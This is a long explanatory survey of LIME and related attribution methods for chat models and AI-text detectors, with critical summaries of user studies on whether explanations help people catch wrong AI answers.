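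The method's design could also raise agreement with human annotators without making the explanations more faithful. LIME-LLM tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and uses a language model to reverse their effect. A large score for "terrible" then partly reflects an idea of which words carry sentiment that the annotators share.

LIME-LLM is practical for short texts. The 150 explanations took 58 minutes with Claude, or 23 seconds each, while LLiMe took 11 hours and failed on 86% of the hateful posts, probably because of safety filters. Longer texts are untested. Twenty copies can't determine separate scores for the hundred or so distinct words in a typical ChatGPT answer, so sampling would become a problem again. Because the surrogate is still a sum, its scores still wouldn't distinguish "both" from "either".

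For a detector, half of the prompts would have to ask the language model for words that make the answer look human-written, or machine-written if the verdict was "human". With sentiment, the model can use the meanings of words like "terrible" and "great". With a detector, it would have to guess what affects the verdict, which is what the reviewer wanted to learn from the explanation.

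## Applying LIME to the chat model itself

Researchers have also used LIME on the chat model that writes the answer. LIME alters the model's input, such as a question or a source passage, and measures how the answer changes. The highlights then appear on the input instead of the answer, and show which parts of the input the answer depended on.

Applying LIME to the chat model itself requires the original prompt and access to the model. A teacher who receives a finished answer usually has neither, and a guessed prompt might produce a different answer with a different explanation. LIME also shows little when the prompt is a bare question, because most facts in the answer then come from the model's training. The method is most useful when someone has supplied a text and wants to know whether the model relied on it, such as an editor who has asked for a summary of a report.

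### Turning an answer into a number

LIME needs a numeric output. A detector returns one, but a chat model returns text, so the user has to choose a score that measures how much of the original answer remains when the input changes.

If the model's probabilities are available, the obvious choice is the probability of the original answer. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The software feeds in the altered prompt followed by the original answer, and reads off the probability of each token in that answer. The model doesn't have to write anything new. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer:

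log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(tₖ | prompt, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the answer's tokens.

Suppose a user gives a chat model a leaflet with three sentences: "Each tablet contains 500 mg", "Adults may take up to four tablets a day" and "Keep the tablets dry". The user asks for the most an adult may take in a day, and the model answers "2,000 mg". The table shows invented probabilities of that answer when sentences are removed from the leaflet. The "Keep the tablets dry" sentence doesn't affect the probability, so four rows cover all eight possible versions of the leaflet.

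| Sentences left in the leaflet | Probability of "2,000 mg" | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and dose | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Strength only | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Dose only | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.30 |

If all copies are weighted equally, a surrogate fitted to the probabilities gives the strength and dose sentences 0.40 each and the storage sentence 0, but its prediction for every copy is off by 0.10. A surrogate fitted to the logarithms gives the first two sentences 1.10 each and makes no error, because each of these two sentences triples the answer's probability whether or not the other is present, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use log-probabilities partly because they tend to behave more like a sum.

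The drawback is that this number depends on the exact wording of the answer. If an altered prompt made the model more likely to write "2 grams", the probability of "2,000 mg" would fall, even though both are the same amount.

Many commercial models return only text, so the software has to let the model write a new answer for every copy and measure how similar it is to the original answer. The choice of measure matters a lot, because a general one might rate "4,000 mg" as very close to "2,000 mg" when the difference is the only thing the user cares about. Small changes to a prompt can also lead to quite different wording, which adds noise, as Picov and Goru (2026) point out in *RoPE-LIME*. SHAP needs a similarity score too, and *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that the method has no well-founded theory for open-ended text.

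Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several measures on news summaries. Explanations based on log-probability performed best across different tests. The closest substitute was BERTScore, which uses a language model to match the tokens of two texts by meaning.

### What to remove, and how often

For long inputs, removing whole sentences works better than removing single words, which breaks the grammar and takes many queries. The text stays readable and there are far fewer combinations, so the three-sentence leaflet needs only eight copies. But a sentence with two facts gets one score, so the highlight can't show which fact mattered.

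Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) show in *ContextCite* that this can take little computation. Their method closely resembles LIME. It removes random sets of source sentences, records the log-odds of the original answer, and fits a weighted sum with the lasso, which sets most weights to zero. In one example it needed only 32 copies for a source of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but the lasso can if only a few sentences matter. In their tests with summaries and questions, there were usually only a few sentences whose removal changed the answer's probability by a factor of at least two, which was their threshold for relevance.

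A weighted sum also seems less limiting here than it was for words in a detector. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that such sums are often good at predicting the effect of removing sources. They can still mislead when two sentences state the same fact, because the model needs only one of them.

Picov and Goru save queries in another way. They call the closed model once to get the answer, then use a smaller open model to measure how probable that answer is under altered prompts. They compared this method with an earlier adaptation of LIME on 50 questions in which they had marked the five words they considered most influential. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, their method scored 0.563 and the earlier one 0.431. Neither result is impressive, and agreement with hand-picked words measures plausibility. A more basic problem is that the explanation describes the small model,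 so if the two models rely on different sentences, the highlights will be wrong about the one that wrote the answer.

### ChatGPT's own ratings against LIME

An early study, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023), avoided the problem of generated text by using ChatGPT as a classifier. ChatGPT labelled 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, gave its confidence as a number, and rated the importance of every word. The study compared these ratings with those from LIME and from occlusion, which deletes one word at a time. ChatGPT's probabilities were not available, so both methods used its stated confidence instead.

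None of the three methods was clearly best. When ChatGPT gave its verdict before its word ratings, deleting the top-rated words lowered the number it typed by an average of 0.27 for both LIME and ChatGPT's own ratings, and by 0.20 for occlusion. Other methods did better on other measures. Yet the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered.

The likely reason is that ChatGPT's number hardly moved. It gave round figures such as 0.8 and 0.9, and deleting a single word often changed nothing. When ChatGPT rated the words first, 82.6% of words could be deleted individually without changing the number. In a sentence about "one of the greatest" adventure films, with "ever" already deleted, deleting "greatest" lowered the number only from 0.90 to 0.80. Later, when almost no words were left, deleting "One" lowered it from 0.80 to 0.50. Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT could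 guess the missing words or treat the gaps as typing errors. They also concede that their tests may not have been sensitive enough to tell good explanations from bad ones.

LIME was also slow, taking about 20 minutes per explanation even with an average of only 183 copies. ChatGPT gave its own word ratings along with the verdict, but asking for them lowered its accuracy. It was 92% accurate when it only had to classify, 88% when it rated the words afterwards and 85% when it rated them first.

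*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) studied three small open models and found that the words the models picked agreed well with human judgement but did not necessarily describe how the models had decided. Self-ratings therefore warrant caution, because they can be easy to believe even when they are inaccurate.

### Replacing facts instead of deleting words

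*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how to avoid broken prompts with Captum, an open-source library from Meta that includes LIME. Users mark the facts in a prompt and supply realistic replacements. In a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, the software can replace "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "lawyer" with "doctor". It can also change linked facts together, such as the city and state, so that the prompt doesn't place Seattle in Florida.

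The researchers used a sampling version of SHAP to measure how parts of an unfinished sentence about Dave's interests affected the language model's probability of continuing it with "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golf, which on a natural-log scale means that it nearly tripled the probability, about as much as each important sentence in the leaflet. It scored −0.88 for hiking. The name "Dave" counted towards golf and against cooking, which the researchers describe as a potentially biased association.

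Such scores measure the effect of the original words relative to the chosen replacements. For example, "Palm Coast" may make hiking less likely than a city near mountains would, but not less likely than another town on a flat coast would. The paper demonstrates the software but does not test whether its explanations are faithful or help readers.

### From sentences down to phrases

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' framework, MExGen, scores sentences first and then splits the most important ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME, C-LIME, uses about ten copies per unit and changes at most three units in each. Every copy therefore stays close to the original, unlike in standard LIME.

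The researchers tested it on 100 articles from each of two news collections and on 200 questions about short passages. They removed the highest-scoring parts of each input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed. Higher figures in the table are better, but they can be compared only within a row. L-SHAP is a version of SHAP limited to neighbouring units, and PartitionSHAP is the SHAP library's default for text.

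| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions on passages, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

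The paper says that C-LIME consistently outperformed the other methods, but L-SHAP tied with it once and beat it once. Removing one unit at a time scored at most 14% lower than C-LIME with about a tenth of the queries, which makes it attractive to anyone on a budget. For a short source, an editor could do it by hand.

In the reader study, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company compared pairs of explanations, each shown as highlights on the same news article. They also saw the article's summary, and chose the explanation that seemed to better show how the model had produced it. Between 55% and 60% chose explanations based on BERTScore, and about 35% chose those based on log-probability, although log-probability had done better in the automated tests. The practitioners also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed about equally well. Their ratings of C-LIME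 and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly.

The participants' impressions were therefore a poor guide to the automated results. No participant had to predict what the model would do or find an error in a summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured how people perceived the explanations, not the explanations' fidelity.

### LIME as a baseline in 2026

By August 2026, LIME had become a baseline for newer methods. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to sentences in two versions. One measures the log-probability of a chosen sentence in the answer. The other needs only text and uses BERTScore to compare new answers with that sentence.

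Their own method trains a separate network on a chat model's prompts and answers, which takes 20,000 queries. It can then explain new answers without querying the chat model. LIME needed 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of about 15 sentences, so the new method uses fewer in total once it has explained more than 20 answers. LIME would need only eight queries for a three-sentence prompt, so with short questions the new method would have to explain many more answers before it used fewer queries than LIME.

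For the main test, the researchers turned tables of facts about people into short sentences and had a model write a biography from them. They then ran the model again with only the sentences an explanation had selected, and once more with only the remaining ones. The score is the share of a target sentence's content that reappears in the new text when the model gets the selected sentences, minus the share that reappears when it gets the remaining ones. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B using three measures of how much content reappears. Entailment measures whether the new text implies the original sentence.

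| Method | Entailment | Similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own ratings | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME beat the new method on all three measures. It also beat Llama's own ratings, a clearer result than Huang and colleagues got with single words in 2023. Access to probabilities raised LIME's entailment score only slightly, to 0.149. Removing one sentence at a time, which also used probabilities, scored 0.123 with a tiny fraction of the queries.

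The string-matching results are a reason for caution about the measures. String matching looks for shared words and never runs the model, yet it scored best by a wide margin on log-probability and beat only random selection on entailment. The task is unusually easy for it because the facts often reappear almost word for word in these biographies. The score also favors methods that select many sentences, because a larger selection preserves more of the answer and leaves less behind. The new method has a penalty that keeps its selections small, so part of LIME's lead may come from selecting more.

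The paper reports similar results for Gemma 2 9B, but these deserve little weight. On entailment, the Gemma scores for four methods, including LIME, are exactly 0.180 higher than the Llama scores when the model is given only the selected sentences, and exactly 0.060 higher when it is given the rest. Separate measurements of two models should not differ by the same amounts, to three decimal places, across four methods.

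### Predicting the model's next answer

Forward simulation, the test that LIME failed with detectors in Vienna, also works for chat models. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 in place of human participants. GPT-4 read ten yes-or-no questions with another model's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted that model's answer to a new question. The questions covered 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions.

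No explanation method reliably helped. For one model, the average prediction error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. A check with ten people on some of the questions led to the same overall conclusion. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, though. For an artificial model with a known rule, even a vague description of the rule cut the error from 0.54 to 0.30.

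Mills and colleagues tested contrasting examples, the model's own written reasons, attention weights and Integrated Gradients, but not LIME. Attention weights and Integrated Gradients are the closest to LIME, because GPT-4 received them as lists of the 25 highest-scoring tokens. The result is a reason to doubt that word lists help with prediction, but it is only indirect evidence about LIME.

Newer results for sentences are more encouraging. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and a model's answer, and asked it to predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage. Telling GPT-5-mini which sentence MExGen scored highest raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the answering model. Naming the top word changed the share by about one point at most, and sometimes lowered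 it. Providing the answering model's own step-by-step reasoning raised the share most, by 18 to 24 points.

These gains may be weaker evidence about the models than they seem. An explanation can help simply by teaching the predictor about the subject, so Mills and colleagues chose questions without a correct answer. Hong and Roth used questions from a reading test, which do have correct answers. When they used Llama's reasoning to predict the answers of two other models, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. About three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama, and the same may be true of the highlighted sentences. GPT-5-mini made all the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that people would benefit.

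### Why dependence doesn't establish correctness

For an editor, the most useful result is a list of the source sentences an answer relied on. If the highest scores fall on the relevant passage, the model probably used it. If every score is close to zero, the answer probably came from the model's training, or the source repeats the fact so often that no single sentence matters.

LIME scores don't show whether the answer is true. If a misprint in the leaflet allowed eight tablets a day and the model answered "4,000 mg", LIME could give the strength and dose sentences exactly the same scores as before. A model that gave the correct limit from its training data, without using the leaflet, would get scores near zero, so the highlights would make the dangerous answer look better grounded than the safe one.

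A model can also rely on a correct source and misreport it. Rezaee and colleagues include a biography of the baseball player Craig Paquette that Llama was told to write using only a list of facts. The list gives his date of birth as 28 March 1969, but Llama wrote March 28, 1968. Because the day and month are right, the model almost certainly used the sentence giving his birth date, and LIME would probably highlight it. Llama also changed his debut from 1993 to 1992 and his home runs from 99 to 379.

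Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between sources that caused a statement and sources that support it. Their method, ContextCite, finds only the causes, but a statement is less likely to be accurate if the source that caused it doesn't support it. They found that a language model became much better at checking its own statements when it received the sources ContextCite had identified. An editor could make the same check on the Paquette biography by comparing the highlighted birth date with Llama's version. The misprinted leaflet would pass this check because it does support "4,000 mg", and only a second source would reveal the mistake.

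## Do explanations help people notice a wrong answer?

Most people who review an answer want to know whether it is correct. The experiments on whether explanations help with this tested highlights from methods other than LIME, reasons written by people or chatbots, and links to sources. Their accuracy figures can't be applied to LIME, which may pick better or worse words than the methods tested. People would probably react to LIME's highlights in a similar way, though, because highlighted words that seem to support an answer look much the same whichever method chose them. This matters mainly when LIME explains a chat model's answer and highlights the source text, since highlights for a detector's verdict concern only authorship.

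### Agreeing more and judging better

An explanation can raise a reviewer's accuracy without helping them notice a single extra mistake. Suppose an AI system is right a share p of the time, and a reviewer accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Then

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

If an explanation makes the reviewer more willing to accept any answer, so that a and b both rise by d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1) · d. Accepting ten percentage points more of both right and wrong answers raises accuracy by five points if the system is right 75% of the time, but leaves it unchanged if the system is right half the time. The reviewer has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones only if the gap, a − b, has grown.

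In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made participants more accurate, but only because they followed the system more often. They got no better at spotting its errors. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more, although the system was right just as often when the assessments disagreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. A reviewer who gets the same highlighted words from LIME and SHAP might feel reassured in the same way.

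More agreement doesn't always bring even this gain. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people a table of facts about a person and GPT-4o's prediction of that person's income bracket or whether they would pass a course. The predictions were right about 70% of the time. Some participants got no explanation, while others got a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

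Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), although participants with neutral explanations followed GPT-4o significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy didn't improve because agreement with wrong predictions rose as much as agreement with right ones, and sometimes more. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance further, but reliance levelled off with the extreme version, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

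Participants in that experiment had little to check an explanation against, because a table of facts about a student does not contain the final result. Even a careful reader could not have confirmed the prediction. Reviewers who have a source text are better able to check an answer.

### Highlights from people and from machines

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied a task much like an editor's. They took questions and passages of 125 to 175 words from a reading-comprehension dataset and had the language model BERT answer the questions. Every correct answer appears in its passage, so a careful reader can always find it. They left out LIME because they thought local surrogate methods like it suited classification better than generated text, which involves too many features. Later adaptations of LIME that score whole sentences partly address that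 objection.

In the first step, 40 people answered questions from the same set and explained their answers, either by highlighting the passage or in writing. They produced 156 explanations, 74 highlighted and 82 written. The highlights averaged about 15 words. Of the written explanations, 60 copied or paraphrased the passage. Only six clarified a confusing point or contrasted the answer with a tempting wrong one. Another nine defended a wrong answer based on a misreading of the text, and seven were poor attempts.

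The researchers generated machine highlights with Integrated Gradients and conservative LRP, which traces an answer back through the model's layers to the words of the input. Both methods score every word, but the researchers showed only the top 15 to match what people had done. The machine scores overlapped with people's highlights by less than a quarter. The researchers also told ChatGPT to explain "why the provided answer is correct", even when it was wrong.

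A new group of 136 people then each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, without knowing how many were right. The researchers told them that all the answers and explanations came from an AI system. Every explanation supported its answer.

Participants accepted 515 of the 544 right answers (95%) but rejected only 283 of the 544 wrong ones (52%). The table gives the results by group. The highlight groups and the text groups saw different questions, so each set of questions has its own control group without explanations.

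| Explanation | Correct judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlight questions** | | |
| None | 95 of 120 | 79% |
| Integrated Gradients | 97 of 120 | 81% |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 | 73% |
| People's highlights | 92 of 128 | 72% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 86 of 120 | 72% |
| **Text questions** | | |
| None | 87 of 120 | 73% |
| People's written explanations | 92 of 120 | 77% |
| ChatGPT's explanations | 81 of 120 | 68% |
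| Sentences copied from the passage | 81 of 120 | 68% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and with about 15 people per group the experiment could have detected only large ones. The paper doesn't report each group's results separately for right and wrong answers, so the figures below are rough estimates. The nine groups made only 29 mistakes on right answers in total, about three per group, so nearly all the variation must come from wrong answers. If each group made three mistakes on right answers, readers caught about 24 of 60 wrong answers with ChatGPT's explanations and about 30 without explanations. The same method gives 40 of 60 with Integrated Gradients and 38 without highlights.

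By contrast, participants rated people's highlights as more helpful than those of either machine method, with a 1.2-point lead over Integrated Gradients on a five-point scale. They also rated simply highlighting the answer in the passage as more helpful than both machine methods. Participants rated every type of explanation as more helpful and of higher quality when the answer was right. They rated the quality of people's highlights above that of Integrated Gradients for right answers, but gave the highlight types similar quality ratings for wrong ones.

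Trust can't be divided in this way, because participants rated it only once, after all eight answers. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the types of highlight. Among the written explanations, people trusted copied sentences more than ChatGPT's explanations, although the two groups made the same number of correct judgements.

### How a helpful explanation can do harm

One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The right answer is "Khagan", but BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The passage does say he was "posthumously declared" the founder of that dynasty, and conservative LRP highlighted those two words. A reader who follows the highlights finds BERT's answer next to a word that matches the question, and may well stop there. With scattered highlights, or none, the reader would have had to read the whole passage and might have found "Khagan",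 which appears earlier in the same sentence.

The better an explanation supports a wrong answer, the more likely people are to accept it, which Pafla and colleagues call the dilemma of AI errors. As evidence, they report that participants who found the explanations more helpful made fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI system more (−0.38). Participants also rated Integrated Gradients lowest, spent longer on its highlights than on people's, and judged most accurately with it.

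These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Half the answers were wrong, so anyone inclined to accept answers was bound to score badly. The same people would have scored well with a system that was right 95% of the time. Low trust could also be a result of scoring well, since someone who has caught three or four wrong answers has good reason to give the system a low trust rating at the end. People using Integrated Gradients did about as well as people without highlights, so the method may have done no harm only because it had little influence.

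Readers shown machine highlights reviewed wrong answers from BERT, while readers shown human highlights reviewed wrong answers from people who had misread the passage. The human mistakes may have been harder to spot regardless of the highlights, which further complicates the comparison between human and machine highlights.

The mechanism is still plausible, and the researchers noticed something like it in themselves. When they looked at the machine highlights before the experiment, they liked those that marked the words they would have chosen and were disappointed by the others. They call this explanation confirmation bias. It would affect LIME in the same way, because highlights can look sensible even when the answer is wrong.

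This is difficult partly because scores for single words can't show whether an answer fits the evidence. Sun describes an alternative that scores pairs of words, one from a claim and one from the evidence, to show which parts correspond. In the Genghis Khan example, a link between "title" in the question and "title" in the passage would lead the reader to "Khagan", but a link between the two occurrences of "posthumously" would lead back to the mistake.

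### ChatGPT's reasons against the evidence

Reviewers can also read the evidence itself. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared reading evidence with reading explanations. In the study, 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half were false. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages, the passages together with the explanation, or ChatGPT's arguments for both sides.

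The table splits the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right or wrong, even for groups that didn't see the verdict. The last column is the gap defined earlier, the share of right verdicts people agreed with minus the share of wrong verdicts they agreed with.

| Participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 |
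| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who saw only the claim. They also spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they apparently didn't notice anything was wrong. The overall results mostly obscure this problem and favor explanations. Accuracy was 74% with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with the claim alone, and reading an explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for passages.

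The explanations did more than make people agree, though. The gap was 22 points, compared with 10 in the group without help, and it would have fallen below 10 if readers had adopted some of ChatGPT's verdicts without thinking. Among those who rejected a wrong explanation, 41% had noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

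Whether explanations or passages give higher accuracy depends on how often the AI system is right. Compared with readers given passages, readers given explanations were 8 points more accurate when ChatGPT's verdict was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations therefore give higher overall accuracy when more than about 70% of the verdicts are right. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time in the experiment, and current models are more accurate than the GPT-3.5 version that wrote these explanations, so explanations are the better choice for someone who wants the highest average accuracy. They are less suitable for a reviewer whose job is to catch the remaining errors, because readers given explanations missed about two thirds of the wrong verdicts.

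A participant who accepted every ChatGPT verdict would have scored 78%, which is also higher than the average of either group. This is a common result. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. ChatGPT can argue well for a false claim. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated the error, and its opposing argument gave the right rank. Readers without other evidence had to decide which argument sounded better. In about a quarter of cases, however, both arguments reached the same conclusion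 even though ChatGPT was told to argue opposite sides, and this was a useful clue.

Si and colleagues concluded that adding an explanation to the passages had no advantage over the passages alone, but with only 16 people per group, they could easily have missed one. Weighting the two columns by ChatGPT's accuracy gives the combination an overall accuracy of about 77%, the highest of the five groups. But its gap is no larger than that of the passages alone, so any gain would come from agreeing with ChatGPT more often, as with the used cars.

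### Links to sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources in a larger experiment. They gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Participants didn't know that half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links led to real and mostly accurate pages.

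| Theta's answer came with | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 3.0 |

The gaps are negative because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those that most people got wrong in a pilot, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more likely than its right ones. The low figures for wrong answers therefore don't measure how well people do with ordinary questions, and the differences between the rows matter more.

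Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Accuracy on wrong answers fell from 21.8% to 17.2%, which is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped people catch errors. Sources raised accuracy by 6 points on right answers and 10 on wrong ones, and their effect on agreement differed significantly between the two. Few of the aids in these experiments improved people's judgement in this way.

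Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of the benefit. Accuracy on wrong answers fell from 31.8% to 23.1%, while accuracy on right answers rose. The same happened when Si and colleagues added ChatGPT's explanation to the Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell from 54% to 43% where ChatGPT was wrong and rose from 79% to 87% where it was right. One likely reason is that a fluent explanation makes checking seem unnecessary. Theta's users clicked on sources slightly less often when they also had an explanation, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

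Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When a wrong answer came with sources, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Even those who clicked accepted the wrong answer more often than not. People who click may also be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Contradictions helped too, as they had in the fact-checking experiment. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one by accident. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is only about half. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when an explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it didn't, so they still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers that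 came with a contradiction. The researchers did not choose which explanations would contain contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could point out such contradictions to users. LIME could not do this because it cannot compare two statements.

### Crowdworkers and journalists

The most favourable result for explanations comes from *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists rated the truthfulness of eight news items before and after seeing a rating from a simulated AI system. One version of the system gave only its rating. Another added a readability score and highlights, which the researchers made by hand to mark emotional language and statements worth checking. A third added a short written explanation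 drawn from the work of human fact-checkers.

Averaged over the three versions, the system's help raised crowdworkers' accuracy from 73% to 82%, above the system's own 75%. Journalists improved only from 88% to 89%. Crowdworkers were still significantly less accurate than journalists when given highlights, but not when given written explanations, and the researchers concluded that written explanations bring laypeople close to expert level. That conclusion needs caution because no version had more than ten journalists, and a comparison with so few people can easily miss a real difference.

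The system gave deliberately wrong ratings for two of the eight items, one true and one false. The researchers chose clear-cut cases to give people a fair chance of noticing. Crowdworkers and journalists both followed these ratings less than the correct ones, which shows some judgement. But their accuracy on the two items still fell after they saw the system's output, while it rose on the other six. Journalists followed the wrong ratings much less than crowdworkers did. Schmitt and colleagues report that the written explanations, the version that helped crowdworkers most, also led to blind trust in the system. With only two wrongly rated items, the experiment can't show how far these results apply to other errors.

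Crowdworkers found both kinds of explanation more useful than the rating alone and trusted the system more when they had them. Their ratings of highlights and written explanations did not clearly differ, although only the written explanations appeared to bring their judgments closer to the journalists'. In the Vienna experiment, too, readers' high ratings of LIME did not reliably indicate what they could do with it.

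A likely reason for the difference is that the written explanations could include outside facts that a layperson could use to judge the article, while the highlights only marked words already in it. LIME has the same limit when it highlights a source text. With the misprinted leaflet, only a second source would reveal the mistake.

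## Other ways to help readers recognise machine-written text

Reviewers can seldom look up who wrote a short answer, so researchers have tried to help them with similar passages of known origin, written explanations, hints and practice. In some experiments, people judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. In others, they see a detector's verdict and judge whether it is right, which measures how well they can supervise the detector.

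### Similar passages from known texts

Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) built *ExaGPT*, a detector that works a little like a plagiarism check. It compares a new text with a collection of texts of known origin, 2,000 by people and 2,000 by a language model in the main tests. For every passage of up to 20 tokens in the new text, it finds the ten most similar passages in the collection. If eight of the ten come from machine texts, the passage scores 0.8. The detector then divides the text into separate passages, favouring long ones with close matches, and averages their scores. If the average is above the cutoff, it labels the text machine-written.

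Readers see the passages in colour and can hover over one to read its ten matches. In one example, a machine-written passage gives a novel's year of publication and then says that it "tells the story of a young Jewish slave". Most of the matches come from other machine-written summaries, including one with nearly the same wording about a different book and a character called Michael Beard. A reader can see at once that the wording is formulaic, which highlighting "novel" or "story" would not reveal. The display is also more faithful than LIME's, because the verdict is the average of the scores on screen.

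Koike and colleagues compared ExaGPT with three other detectors that explain their results: a RoBERTa classifier with SHAP highlights, LR-GLTR and DNA-GPT. LR-GLTR colours each word by how easily a language model could have predicted it. DNA-GPT cuts a text off partway, has a language model finish it several times, and marks the phrases that the original ending shares with the generated ones. None of the three used LIME, so SHAP is the closest comparison.

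Two students and two researchers, all with a background in language technology, judged whether each detector's verdicts were right. They saw 96 verdicts per detector, half of them wrong.

| Evidence | Correct judgements out of 96 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP highlights (RoBERTa) | 46 | 47.9% |
| Shared phrases (DNA-GPT) | 51 | 53.1% |
| Predictable words (LR-GLTR) | 55 | 57.3% |
| Similar passages (ExaGPT) | 59 | 61.5% |

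Accepting every verdict would have given 48 correct judgements. Only ExaGPT's result differs significantly from guessing (p ≈ 0.03), by a rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent. It leads LR-GLTR by just four judgements.

An odd cutoff may partly explain SHAP's poor result. In most of the test collections, RoBERTa ranked machine texts above human ones almost perfectly. Given that ranking, a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of human texts should catch at least 95% of machine texts, yet the paper reports accuracies as low as 50% at that setting. If the reader test used the same cutoffs, many of RoBERTa's wrong verdicts came from a badly placed cutoff. SHAP can't reveal this because it explains only the score.

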